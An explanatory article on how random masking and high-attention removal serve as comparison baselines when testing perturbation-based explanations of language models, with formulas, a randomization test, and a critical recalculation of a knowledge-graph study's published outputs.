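# Random masking and high-attention removal as baselines for perturbation-based explanations of language models

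## What is compared when an explanation is tested by perturbation?

A large language model turns an input text into an output text through billions of numerical operations, and nobody can tell from those numbers which part of the input mattered. In perturbation-based explanation, an investigator runs the model, changes part of the input (the perturbation), runs the model again and scores how much the output changed. The more the output changes, the more important that part of the input is considered to be.

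Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, illustrate the procedure with a short passage about the singer Beyoncé. Asked where she was born, a model answers that she was born and raised in Houston. If only the first sentence of the passage remains, the model replies that the context does not say, and the new answer scores 0.01 for agreement with the old one. If the words "Born in Houston" remain as well, the score is 0.4. The simplest systematic version of this, leave-one-out, drops one part at a time and gives part $s$ the score

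$$\xi_s = S(x) - S(x^{(s)})$$

where $x$ is the full input, $x^{(s)}$ is the input without part $s$, and $S$ is a function that turns the model's output into a number. $S$ can be the average log probability that the model gives to its original answer or, where only text is available, the similarity between the old answer and the new one. The choice matters more than one might expect. On one summarization task, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found rank correlations of only 0.43 to 0.58 between importance scores from log probabilities and scores from text-based measures.

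The procedure produces an explanation, which is either a ranking of the parts or a set of parts marked as important. The explanation may be wrong, and the investigator can test it with another round of perturbation by removing the top parts and observing what happens to the output. To judge the result, the investigator also needs a baseline, a second perturbation, usually of the same kind and size, applied to parts the explanation did not pick.

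Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *OmniTrace*, keep these objects apart clearly. Their method ranks the passages and images in a prompt by how much a generated answer drew on them. To test a ranking they hold the model's answer fixed, hide the top-ranked items behind blank placeholders of the same length, and record the drop $\Delta$ in the answer's average log probability. Then they hide the same number of items at random and subtract:

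$$\text{lift} = \Delta(\text{top}) - \mathbb{E}\,\Delta(\text{random})$$

Here the explanation is the ranking, the perturbation hides the top items, and the baseline hides random ones. With two of fifteen items hidden, one model showed a lift of 0.351 natural-log units per token (a word or a piece of one), which means that hiding the top-ranked pair left the answer's typical per-token probability about 30 per cent lower than hiding a random pair did. *XU-RS* (2026) uses the same design on single tokens. It blanks the highest-ranked token, measures the change in the model's uncertainty, and subtracts the average change over 20 random draws.

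The most common baseline is random removal, but an investigator can also remove whatever received the most attention in the model or whatever another explanation method ranked first.

### The other meaning of "baseline"

Much of the literature uses "baseline" to mean something else. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced Integrated Gradients, which measures each feature's contribution relative to a "baseline input" that represents the absence of all features. This input can be a black picture for an image model or an embedding of zeros for a text model, where an embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model. The contributions add up to the difference between the network's output on the real input and its output on the baseline input, so changing the baseline input changes the contributions.

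*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) says that the choice of replacement value defines what counts as the absence of a feature. Black pixels are features too, and a score measured against black confuses "important to the model" with "not black". *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses a mask token as the replacement, which appeared constantly during its model's training. It notes that autoregressive models, which write text from left to right, never learned to treat any token as missing information.

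From here on, a "filler" is whatever replaces a removed element, and a "baseline" is always a comparison perturbation. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) uses the terms similarly, with "filler tokens" for replacements and "baseline" for the methods it competes against. Other papers use "baseline" differently. In *XGRAG*, Li, Bladinieres and colleagues (2026) call the model's answer to the unedited input the "baseline answer", and in *Explaining Fine-Tuned LLMs via Counterfactuals*, Wang, Chen and Kabir (2025) call the model before its extra training the "baseline model". Below, these are called the original output and the untuned model, respectively.

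### A pipeline written out as text

A knowledge graph stores facts as named nodes joined by typed edges. A language model takes text as input, so the graph must be converted to text first. *KGRAG-Ex* (Balanos, Chasanis and colleagues, 2025), for instance, converts paths through a medical knowledge graph into short paragraphs.

The running example comes from Wang and colleagues. It is a pipeline for transcript assembly, the reconstruction of the RNA copies that cells make of their genes from millions of short sequenced fragments, called reads. The data come from the NCBI database, a public archive in the United States, and pass through four programs. Hisat2 finds the place in a reference genome where each read belongs. Samtools converts and sorts the resulting alignment files. Scallop joins the aligned reads into whole transcripts. Gffcompare checks those transcripts against a reference list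 of known ones. Each program takes in a file that an earlier step produced, and in simplified form the graph reads:

- NCBI database → *download* → reads
- reads → *input* → Hisat2 → *output* → alignments
- alignments → *input* → Samtools → *output* → sorted alignments
- sorted alignments → *input* → Scallop → *output* → transcripts
- transcripts → *input* → Gffcompare → *output* → evaluation

Given the whole graph, the model returns the four tools.

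Node content is a node's name, type and attributes. For Scallop, that means the word "Scallop", the label "tool" and any description attached to it. Structural context is everything that depends on the node's position in the graph. For Scallop, it includes the edges from the sorted alignments and to the transcripts, those two neighbours, and the path from NCBI to Gffcompare, which has to pass through Scallop. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* that nodes may have no labels, in which case only their arrangement can determine what kind of graph it is.

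A mask records which nodes or edges to keep. Yuan and colleagues distinguish discrete masks, which hold only zeros and ones, from soft masks, which may hold any value in between. Even with a discrete mask, "remove this node" can mean different edits. Li and colleagues delete the node and all its edges, but keep both endpoints when they remove an edge. In an example from Balanos and colleagues, the node's name is removed but the relations around it stay in the text, so the phrase "is risk factor for" after pulmonary hypoplasia (underdeveloped lungs) has no object.

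A fine-tuned model is one that has been trained further on a smaller, specialized body of data. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters on material about bioinformatics tools. They used LoRA, a technique that freezes the original parameters and trains a small added set, in this case 6.8 million parameters, or less than 0.1% of the total. In Yan and colleagues' description, each attention head (a component that gathers information from the text so far) distributes one unit of weight over the positions it reads from as the model produces each token, and a position's attention weight is its share of that unit. High-attention removal deletes the nodes whose text received the largest shares.

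### Scoring the difference

When the output is a list of tools, Wang and colleagues use three measures of change that need only the list before the edit, $A$, and the list after it, $B$.

Jaccard similarity is the number of tools that the lists share, divided by the number of different tools in both together:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns $A$ into $B$. Shared-prefix overlap, which Wang and colleagues call path overlap, counts how many tools agree from the start of the lists before the first disagreement, and divides by the length of the shorter list:

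$$P(A,B) = \frac{|\text{prefix}(A,B)|}{\min(|A|,|B|)}$$

Jaccard similarity and prefix overlap range from 0 to 1, and identical lists score 1. Edit distance is 0 for identical lists and increases as they differ more. The invented outputs below illustrate all three measures for the original list Hisat2, Samtools, Scallop, Gffcompare.

| Output after the edit | Jaccard | Edit distance | Prefix overlap |
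|---|---|---|---|
| Hisat2, Samtools, Scallop | 0.75 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Hisat2, Scallop, Gffcompare | 0.75 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Samtools, Hisat2, Scallop, Gffcompare | 1.00 | 2 | 0.00 |
| NCBI, Hisat2, Samtools, Scallop, Gffcompare | 0.80 | 1 | 0.00 |
| Hisat2, Samtools, StringTie, Gffcompare | 0.60 | 1 | 0.50 |

Jaccard similarity ignores order, so it is unchanged when a pipeline's steps are in reverse order. Prefix overlap gives the maximum score for a list that stops early, and zero for a complete list with the name of the database in front. In the last row, StringTie replaces Scallop. Both programs assemble transcripts, so the pipeline would still do its job, yet Jaccard similarity is lowest there. All three measures compare the tools' names without accounting for what the tools do.

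A different pair of measures starts from the choice of elements. DeYoung and colleagues set it out in a benchmark that tests explanations of text classifiers. They were after faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the output in fact depends on, which is a separate matter from whether people find the explanation convincing. In DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), *ERASER*, comprehensiveness is the fall in the model's probability for its original answer $j$ once the chosen elements $r$ are gone from the input $x$:

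$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

Sufficiency reverses the edit and keeps nothing but the chosen elements:

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

Suppose a model gives its answer a probability of 0.90, which drops to 0.25 without the chosen elements and to 0.60 with only those elements. Comprehensiveness is then 0.65 and sufficiency is 0.30. Sufficiency in this formula measures a loss, so a good explanation has high comprehensiveness and *low* sufficiency. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) reverses the sufficiency scale so that a higher figure means more of the prediction survives. In this example, one minus the loss gives 0.70. That reading of the word is more natural, so from here on "sufficiency" means how much of the prediction survives when only the chosen elements remain.

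Both ideas also apply to generated lists if a similarity score replaces the probability. One minus the Jaccard similarity after removing a set of nodes gives a rough comprehensiveness, and the Jaccard similarity after keeping only that set gives a rough sufficiency.

### Why a change alone shows little

Balanos and colleagues state the usual inference that a component probably plays a critical role if removing it significantly alters the outcome. Their worked example gives some reason for caution. The model answers a medical question with four options, and it chooses option A when the prompt contains the full path. Deleting the label of one edge changes the answer to C, but deleting the whole statement that contains that edge, which removes more information, leaves the answer at A. The first edit left a broken sentence in the prompt and the second did not. That may fully explain the difference,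 though a single example cannot establish it.

A ranking can also look decisive when the perturbations barely change the answers. Li and colleagues score each component as one minus the similarity between the old and new answers, then divide by the largest score for that question. If any answer changes, at least one component therefore scores 1, even if only the wording changes.

DeYoung and colleagues reported scores for randomly ordered tokens next to those for real explanations. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, removing tokens in order of attention gave an average comprehensiveness of 0.037, only slightly above the 0.034 from removing them in random order. Without the random score, 0.037 would suggest that attention had found something, if not much. LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the outputs on many perturbed inputs, reached 0.212 on the same task, and its lead over random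 order is hard to attribute to deletion alone.

Sundararajan and colleagues warned that a score may fall after a perturbation simply because the altered input is out-of-distribution, meaning that the network saw nothing like it in training. A graph with a part missing from the middle may well be such an input. For the transcript pipeline, Wang and colleagues list 22 outputs from graphs edited by their explanation method, at random or by attention weight, and none of them matches the original four tools.

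## What makes a comparison perturbation a meaningful baseline?

Every listed edit to the transcript pipeline changed the answer, so an investigator can judge the explanation's edits only by comparing them with other edits. The two usual choices are random masks and high-attention removal. Comparing with random masks tests whether the explanation's edits change the answer more often than arbitrary edits do, while comparing with high-attention removal tests whether they change it more often than removing the tokens with the highest attention weights.

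### A null distribution and a rival rule

A random mask removes elements chosen by chance. Scoring many random masks gives a null distribution, the spread of scores to expect when the choice of elements carries no information. If the explanation's score falls well inside that spread, there is no evidence that its choice of elements matters.

High-attention removal is another rule for choosing elements. The model computes attention weights anyway, so anyone with access to its internals can apply the rule with almost no extra computation. Comparing an explanation with it therefore tests whether the explanation improves on a simple heuristic. For a given input and mask size, however, the rule yields one set of elements and therefore one score, which does not show what scores random selection would produce. The rule may itself be little better than chance, as it was on FEVER, so an explanation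 can outperform it and still be close to random.

Random masks cannot show that an explanation was worth the computation. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) say in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* that LIME takes 1,000 model queries for a typical prompt. No number of random masks would reveal whether a simple rule could do as well without those queries.

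Their own results show why both comparisons are necessary. They trained a small network to pick out the prompt sentences that influenced a given sentence of a model's answer, and tested it on short biographies the model had written from lists of facts. The score is how well the answer sentence is preserved when the prompt contains only the selected facts, minus how well it is preserved when those facts are removed. With Llama-3.1-8B and a measure based on log probabilities, the network's selections scored 0.124 and random selections scored −0.180, which suggests the network had learned something. But a rule that simply matches wording between the facts and the answer scored 0.725.

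The order changed when Rezaee and colleagues measured whether the new text still implied the old sentence. The network scored 0.108 and string matching 0.060. They prefer this measure because log probabilities favour any rule that selects facts worded like the answer. The network beats random selection under both measures, but it beats string matching only when implication is measured.

### Random choices rarely score zero

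The score of −0.180 for random selections probably comes from their size. Removing a small random set leaves most of the prompt in place, while keeping only that set leaves very little. The score, which is the difference between these two cases, then falls below zero even though the set was chosen at random, so a method that scored exactly zero could be well above chance.

Random choices can also score above zero. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (June 2026), Hong and Roth tested whether explanations make a model's behaviour easier to predict. One model answers a question about a Wikipedia passage. A second model, the judge, sees the question and answer and predicts how the first will answer another question about the same passage. The judge makes predictions for 1,204 pairs of questions, with and without an explanation, and the explanation's score is the gain in exactly correct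 predictions.

For Llama-3-8B, the gain was 16.9 percentage points when the explanation quoted the sentence ranked highest by the method of Monteiro Paes and colleagues. Quoting a random sentence still gave an average gain of 4.5 points over three rounds of random selection, so about a quarter of the apparent benefit came from showing the judge any sentence. The judge's prompt contains the two questions and the first answer but not the passage, so even a random sentence from the passage gives it new information. When the explanation also named the quoted sentence's most important word, random selection accounted for a larger share of the gain, 4.0 of 8.9 points.

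The remaining 12.5 points for single sentences are good evidence that the selection matters, at least for this model and this judge. Hong and Roth don't mention matching the random sentences to the selected ones for length or position, so those may explain some of the difference. With a second judge, the selected sentence gained only 3.9 points. They ran no random control for that judge, so it is unclear whether the selection helped at all.

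### What a random mask should match

A random mask should differ from the explanation's mask only in which elements it removes. Any other difference could also account for a gap in their scores. For a knowledge graph written out as text, six properties matter.

| Property | Error if the masks differ in it |
|---|---|
| Number of elements | Larger masks usually change the output more. An explanation that marks five nodes can beat random masks of two nodes on size alone. |
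| Tokens removed | Two masks with the same number of nodes can remove very different amounts of text, so nodes with long descriptions look more important than nodes with short names. |
| Node type | When the output is a list of tools, removing tools affects it more directly than removing files. An explanation that picks any tool can win without finding the tool that mattered. |
| Degree (the number of edges at a node) | Deleting a node with ten edges deletes ten relations too. Random masks of nodes with two edges leave more of the graph in place. |
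| Position in the prompt | If the model relies heavily on the first lines of a prompt, an explanation that favours early nodes scores well because of where they stand. |
| Connectedness | A mask that cuts the path from data to result removes the order of the steps as well as a node. Against masks that leave the path whole, it scores well whichever node it contains. |

Published random baselines often match explanations only in the number of elements or tokens perturbed. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compares explanations made of single tokens with explanations made of longer spans. Because spans contain more tokens, the study adjusts how many explanations of each kind it uses so that each kind perturbs the same number of tokens. Its random baseline matches the average number perturbed across the dataset. This is enough to compare averages, but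 on any one input the random mask may be much larger or smaller than the explanation's.

*XU-RS* matches its random baseline to the top-ranked token only in the number of tokens and the operation performed on them. In its medical exam questions, the top-ranked token may come from an answer option while the random ones come from the question. Blanking the top-ranked token changed the model's uncertainty by 0.038 more than blanking a random one, on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% interval of 0.024 to 0.053. The interval excludes zero, so the ranking does better than random choice, but this could be due to a general preference for answer options. Drawing the random tokens from the same part of the prompt as the top-ranked token would test this. The 20 random draws may also include the top-ranked token, which makes the reported advantage slightly too small.

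In the simplified transcript pipeline, a full match is hard to find. The pipeline's ten nodes form a single chain, which splits if any node other than the two ends is removed. Suppose an explanation selects Scallop, which is a tool. A node drawn at random has only a 40% chance of being a tool, and a 20% chance of being an end node, whose removal doesn't split the chain. Requiring a tool with two edges whose removal splits the chain leaves only Hisat2, Samtools and Gffcompare as alternatives. Even these appear at different positions in the text from Scallop, so the match is still incomplete.

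Matching also changes what the comparison tests. In *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers*, Kim, Babiker and colleagues (2026) looked for pairs of features, one from an image and one from a text, that matter more together than separately. On a task that predicts a film's genre from its poster and plot summary, their model scored 0.679. Masking the pairs with the strongest measured interaction lowered the score to 0.560, and masking random pairs lowered it to 0.570. Both sets of pairs came from the same pool, the top tenth of features by individual importance. Without this random baseline, the drop to 0.560 would look like strong evidence that the measured interactions matter.

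Masking any pairs of individually important features therefore produced about nine tenths of the fall. Kim and colleagues attribute the remaining 0.010 to the pairing. That is a fair reading of the design, but a difference that small, from one trained model per dataset, needs to be repeated. Pairs can also share features, so two masks with the same number of pairs may remove different numbers of features and be less closely matched in size than they seem.

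The same reasoning applies to degree in a knowledge graph. If an explanation beats unmatched random masks but not masks matched for degree, the number of edges may account for its success. The investigator can learn this only by running both baselines.

### Variation between masks and variation between runs

Language models usually choose each token by a weighted draw, so one prompt can produce different answers on different runs. The scores of random masks therefore vary for two reasons. If $D_{mr}$ is the change in the output for mask $m$ on run $r$, then

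$$D_{mr} = \mu + a_m + e_{mr}$$

where $\mu$ is the average effect of a random mask, $a_m$ is how far mask $m$ departs from that average, and $e_{mr}$ is the accident of a particular run. With $M$ masks and $R$ runs of each, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{\sigma_a^2}{M} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{MR}$$

where $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_e$ are the standard deviations of $a$ and $e$.

Repeating runs with the same random mask reduces the error from run-to-run noise but not the error from variation between masks. Suppose the effect has a standard deviation of $\sigma_a = 0.20$ across masks and $\sigma_e = 0.10$ across runs of the same mask. Twenty runs of one mask estimate the average effect with a standard error of 0.20, while one run each of twenty masks gives 0.05 with the same number of model queries. The twenty runs of one mask also contribute only one draw to the null distribution.

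A spread reported "over seeds" may reflect variation in the random selection or in the generated text. In the study by Hong and Roth, the three seeds select new random sentences, and the judge runs at a setting meant to give the same answer each time. Rezaee and colleagues average over three seeds because their scores depend on newly generated text, and they report −0.244 ± 0.009 for random selection under the implication measure. The 0.009 describes how much the average over the whole dataset varies between rounds, not how widely random selections differ on a single prompt, which an investigator needs to know to judge an explanation of that prompt.

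Repeated runs of the unedited prompt are still useful for measuring how much the answers vary without an edit. If two answers to the same prompt share on average only 80% of their tools, a similarity of 0.80 after an edit is no evidence that the edit had an effect. Scoring a fixed answer, as Yan and colleagues do, avoids this problem because the model generates nothing new. When new text is unavoidable, the explanation's mask and every random mask should get the same number of runs, because an average of ten runs isn't comparable to the score from a single run.

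### The randomization test

Once the null distribution exists, the test is a matter of counting. The investigator draws $M$ random masks, scores them in the same way as the explanation's mask, and computes

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random scores at least as extreme as the explanation's}}{M + 1}$$

"Extreme" means a larger change in the output if the test removes the chosen elements, and a better-preserved output if it keeps only those elements. The formula treats the explanation's mask as one more random draw. If the explanation's choice of elements carries no information, its mask is equally likely to take any rank among the $M + 1$ masks, so it ranks first with probability $1/(M+1)$. Reaching the conventional threshold of $p = 0.05$ therefore requires at least 19 random masks, and with exactly 19, the explanation's result must be more extreme than all of them.

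| Random masks drawn | Smallest possible p | Random masks that may equal or beat the explanation at p ≤ 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.167 | cannot reach 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.091 | cannot reach 0.05 |
| 19 | 0.050 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.020 | 1 |
| 99 | 0.010 | 4 |
| 999 | 0.001 | 49 |

These figures apply to a single input. A study with many inputs can use fewer draws on each and test the average difference, as *XU-RS* does with 20 draws on each of 100 questions. An investigator with only one pipeline graph can't average over inputs, so all the evidence has to come from the draws.

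A small graph also limits the number of different masks. A graph with ten nodes has ten one-node masks, so an explanation that picks the best one has an exact p-value of 0.10, and further draws only repeat the same masks. If the mask must be one of the graph's four tools, the smallest possible p-value is 0.25. There are 45 two-node masks, which allow a p-value of 0.022, but only six of them consist of two tools. It is therefore hard to get both close matching and a small p-value from one small graph, and the practical remedy is to test more graphs.

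Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, a preprint from March, build an evaluation of explanations around this test. In their worked example, a model gives the phrase "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a score of 0.78 for positive sentiment. An explanation picks "gorgeous" and "seductive". Those two words alone score 0.72 and an empty input scores 0.50, so the share of the signal that survives is

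$$\frac{0.72 - 0.50}{0.78 - 0.50} = 0.79$$

They then suppose that the explanation beats 46 of 50 random sets of the same size, and they take this 92% win rate as strong evidence of faithfulness. By their own formula, however, the four sets it failed to beat give $p = 5/51$, or about 0.098. This is above the usual threshold of 0.05, and the explanation would have to beat at least 49 of the 50 sets to get below it.

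More draws would not help much here either, because a five-word phrase has only ten pairs. Random draws restricted only by size would select the explanation's own pair about five times in 50, and those draws would not count as wins for the explanation. A win rate of 92% is therefore about as high as we could expect even for the best pair. The example illustrates the calculation well, but a phrase this short cannot provide strong evidence about any explanation of it.

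### What ICE found

Basu and Chakraborty applied the method to seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and four English tasks: classifying the sentiment of short film reviews, doing the same for long ones, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and identifying the topic of a news story. They tested two kinds of explanation, one that ranks tokens by attention weight and one that ranks them by gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in a token's representation. For each of up to 500 inputs per task, they kept the top 20% of tokens, deleted the rest, and compared the result with 50 random sets of equal size.

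Basu and Chakraborty tested seven models on four tasks with two kinds of explanation, for a total of 56 configurations. In 18 of these, the average win rate was below 50%, which they class as worse than random. Fourteen of the 18 involve gradients, which ranked the word "a" above every adjective in some reviews.

"Worse than random" overstates many of these results. Sixteen of the 18 win rates lie between 40% and 50%, and nine are within five points of 50%. The published 95% interval around a win rate of 34.2% in one of the German tests runs from 28.7% to 39.7%, or about 5.5 points either way. Ties also lower the win rates slightly because they count against the explanation. For about half of the 18, "no better than random" is the safer description. That is still a serious failing, and raw scores would not have revealed it.

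Attention is often a reasonable baseline, since its win rate was above 50% in 24 of its 28 configurations. But for Llama-3.1-8B on news topics its win rate was 47.5%, so an explanation that beat attention there would have beaten a rule no better than chance.

Raw scores and random comparisons differed more in a second experiment, where the elements were steps in a model's written chain of reasoning. The 120 configurations combined ten models, six tasks and two measures, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Basu and Chakraborty counted a raw score as positive above 0.5 and a win rate as positive above 55%. The two results disagreed in 53 configurations (44%), and in 49 of those only the raw score was positive. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model on a commonsense task had a raw comprehensiveness of 0.95 but a win rate of 19%. Removing almost any step damaged the answer, so the high raw score was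 little evidence that the chosen steps mattered more than others. The 44% figure depends on the two cut-offs, and some configurations are within a few points of them, but results as far apart as Llama's would disagree under any sensible cut-offs.

In a further test on BERT, an older and smaller language model, few individual inputs gave significant results. In 17 of the 20 combinations of five datasets and four explanation methods, no input did. This may be partly because the test drew only 100 random sets per input, which makes the smallest possible p-value 1/101. Basu and Chakraborty also correct for testing many inputs with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. If the correction covers all 500 inputs of a dataset at their threshold of 0.10, no result can count as significant unless at least 50 do, so a weak but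 real effect on 30 inputs would appear as zero.

The token experiments mainly test sufficiency, and removing tokens can produce a different result. In "not a good film", the word "not" alone preserves little of the meaning, but deleting it reverses the verdict. The 18 sufficiency failures therefore do not establish how the same explanations would fare if the investigator removed the top tokens instead.

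### Deletion against infill

A random mask should also be applied with the same operation as the explanation's mask. Basu and Chakraborty always do this, and they found that the choice of operation still affects the result. Besides deleting the unselected tokens, they tried infill, which replaces them with tokens from other examples in the dataset, after filtering out words that would reveal the answer. The film phrase becomes "gorgeous a seductive an". With infill, the share of the signal that survives in the worked example falls from 0.79 to 0.39, and the win rate from 92% to 68%.

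Switching from deletion to infill moved the win rate across the 55% line in five of the 28 attention configurations. The largest change was for Llama-3.2-3B on the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, where the win rate fell from 86.4% under deletion to 42.6% under infill. On long film reviews, the same model's win rate rose from 71.3% to 91.8%, perhaps because deleting four fifths of a long review leaves an out-of-distribution input in which even the right words lose their effect. For Qwen 2.5-7B on the sentence task, the two operations gave almost the same win rate, 77.3% and 77.5%.

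Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting results for both deletion and infill, and treating agreement between them as strong evidence. This is sensible, but they check it against only a handful of clear cases. Neither operation is neutral, because deletion breaks the text and infill can add words that themselves affect the output.

Attention's win rate was much lower with fixed fillers than with deletion. On short reviews with GPT-2, it was 59.8% under deletion and 12.9% when a marker for an unknown word replaced the unselected tokens. Basu and Chakraborty attribute this to degenerate outputs. Ties may explain part of the drop, because each tie counts as a loss, and the explanation ties with the random sets if the model gives the same score to every input full of markers.

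## What did the two baselines show on a knowledge-graph prompt?

In their September 2025 preprint, Wang, Chen and Kabir investigated whether a fine-tuned model depends on particular parts of a knowledge graph. They trained a mask that turns the transcript pipeline into a counterfactual graph, an edited graph intended to change the model's output with few edits. They then compared the mask's effect with that of random masks and attention-based removal on the same prompt, and printed the model's answers.

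The paper concludes that the counterfactual graph changed the answer most, that random masks barely changed its meaning, and that high-attention removal fell in between but was hard to interpret. The printed answers support a weaker conclusion. The counterfactual graph gave the lowest Jaccard similarity for the fine-tuned model, but high-attention removal eliminated as many of the original tools. On the other two measures, several random masks changed the answer at least as much as the counterfactual graph did.

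### The model and its fine-tuning

The model is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model that writes out intermediate steps before answering. DeepSeek made it by training Llama-3.1-8B further on text from the much larger DeepSeek-R1, according to Unsloth's *DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B*, a copy of the developer's documentation.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned this model on material from BioToolKG, their knowledge graph of bioinformatics tools. They stored the frozen parameters at 4-bit precision to save memory and trained the small added set for three passes through the data. The training loss fell below 0.05 within a few hundred steps, so the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 95%. They take this as a sign that the model absorbed the knowledge. It could also mean that the training text was repetitive or that the model memorized it, and measuring the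 loss on new text would help to distinguish these explanations.

### How they trained the mask

Every node $v$ and edge $e$ has a retention weight, $m_v$ or $m_e$, between 0 (remove) and 1 (keep). Wang and colleagues adjust these weights to minimize a loss with six terms:

$$L = L_{\text{structure}} + 400\,L_{\text{semantic}} + 0.05\,L_{\text{entropy}} + 10\,L_{\text{preserve}} + 10\,L_{\text{hard}} + 5\,L_{\text{smooth}}$$

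The structure term adds up the retention weights, with a coefficient $\lambda$ for each type of node and edge:

$$L_{\text{structure}} = 0.1\sum_v \lambda_v m_v + 0.5\sum_e \lambda_e m_e$$

The semantic term compares the original graph $G$ with the edited graph $G'$ after a template has turned both into text:

$$L_{\text{semantic}} = 1 - \cos\big(t(G),\, t(G')\big)$$

Here $t$ is a TF-IDF vector, a list with one weight per word. A word's weight rises with its frequency in the text and falls with the number of texts that contain it. The cosine is 1 when two texts use the same words in the same proportions and 0 when they share no words. An optional factor increases the semantic term when the mask removes nodes whose wording resembles the prompt.

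The other four terms constrain the mask:

- The entropy term is $-\sum [m \log m + (1-m)\log(1-m)]$ over all nodes and edges. It is zero when every weight is exactly 0 or 1, so it favours clear decisions.
- The preserve term adds a penalty if the number of edges kept falls below the number of tools minus one, which is three for this pipeline.
- The hard term adds a penalty if the weight of any node or edge on a list of protected elements falls below 0.5.
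- The smooth term is the average squared gap between an edge's weight and a weighted average of the weights of its two endpoints. It encourages edges to stay or go with their nodes.

The printed loss doesn't match the stated aim of changing the meaning as much as possible with as few deletions as possible. The structure term grows with everything the mask keeps, so minimizing the loss encourages deletions. Minimizing it also keeps the texts similar, because the semantic term grows as they diverge.

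The semantic term would dominate the loss with the printed coefficients. Wang and colleagues set $\lambda_e$ to 4 for input and output edges, so deleting every edge of the simplified pipeline would lower the structure term by about 16, while losing all word overlap would raise the weighted semantic term by 400. Minimizing the loss would therefore probably leave the graph almost intact.

Wang and colleagues report that the semantic loss rose during training and the graph became sparser, so their code probably gives the semantic term the opposite sign from the printed formula. If so, both main terms reward deletion. Nothing in the loss then makes the edit minimal, and only the constraints limit its size.

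The language model is not used in this training. Wang and colleagues present that as an advantage because it makes the explanations more general. Other methods do use the model they explain. *From Explanations to Interventions* (2026) describes one, CF-GNNExplainer, which learns which edges to delete to change a graph network's prediction. Zehtabi Sabeti Moghaddam (2025) uses perturbations to study how parts of a knowledge graph contribute to a language model's responses.

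Word overlap is a poor substitute for the model's behaviour. If TF-IDF counts single words, swapping Samtools and Scallop changes no counts and leaves the semantic loss at zero, even though the steps are now in the wrong order. The trained mask shows which deletions most change the prompt's vocabulary. It would be the same for any model, so it cannot by itself show what this model depends on or what fine-tuning changed. Only the model's outputs can show that, and the baselines are needed to interpret them.

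### The comparison perturbations

Wang and colleagues gave each model eleven edited graphs. One was the counterfactual graph, eight came from random masks and two from attention weights.

Two of the random masks remove as many nodes as the counterfactual mask, along with those nodes' edges. Another two remove as many edges as the counterfactual mask, and two more remove both nodes and edges. These masks ignore node type, so Wang and colleagues added two type-matched random masks, one for nodes alone and one for nodes and edges.

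High-attention removal takes out the nodes with the largest attention weights, matching the number and types of nodes removed by the counterfactual mask. Low-attention removal does the same with the nodes that received the smallest weights. If attention identifies which nodes matter, low-attention removal should change the answer less than high-attention removal.

The random masks therefore match the counterfactual mask in number and, in two cases, in type. Wang and colleagues do not describe matching them on the amount of text removed, node degree, the nodes' position in the prompt, or how connected the remaining graph is.

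### How Wang and colleagues read the results

With the full graph, both the untuned and the fine-tuned model list the pipeline's four tools. With the counterfactual graph, the fine-tuned model lists Ballgown, Cufflinks, Ensembl, Hisat2, IGV, StringTie and VEP. Wang and colleagues call this an entirely different set, although Hisat2 appears in both lists. They report a Jaccard similarity of 0.10, an edit distance of 6 and a prefix overlap of 0.25.

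The paper also reports a cosine comparison of the two outputs, but the text gives 0.544 as a dissimilarity while the results table gives 0.5443 as a similarity, and it is unclear which is correct. If the table is right, the dissimilarity is 0.456.

In their view, most random masks disturb the structure considerably but barely change the meaning, so the edit and its effect have no coherent relation. High-attention removal produces a "moderately strong" shift, with a Jaccard similarity of 0.14, but they rate it below the counterfactual graph on every measure. They also find it difficult to tell whether the output changed because the nodes were missing or because their structural context was broken. The counterfactual graph has the same ambiguity because it also loses nodes.

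Wang and colleagues also argue that random and attention-based masks often leave disconnected or biologically implausible graphs, while the counterfactual graph remains plausible, but they don't report a plausibility score. In the simplified pipeline, deleting any tool breaks the chain, and a mask can't add an edge to repair it, so a counterfactual graph without two or three of the four tools would also be disconnected.

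### The published outputs, recalculated

The table below was recalculated from the lists of tools in Wang and colleagues' preprint, and most of its figures do not appear there. The recalculation ignores differences in capitalization and spelling and counts NCBI as a name, which is necessary to reproduce the preprint's figure of 0.14. The edit distance and prefix overlap for the counterfactual graph come directly from the preprint, because it prints that list in alphabetical order. All columns except the last refer to the fine-tuned model.

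| Edit | Original tools kept | New names | Jaccard | Edit distance | Prefix overlap | Jaccard, untuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual graph | 1 | 6 | 0.10 | 6 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| High-attention removal | 1 | 3 | 0.14 | 4 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| Low-attention removal | 2 | 1 | 0.40 | 3 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| Random nodes, first mask | 3 | 1 | 0.60 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Random nodes, second mask | 3 | 2 | 0.50 | 3 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
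| Random nodes, type-matched | 3 | 1 | 0.60 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Random edges, first mask | 2 | 6 | 0.20 | 6 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| Random edges, second mask | 3 | 2 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
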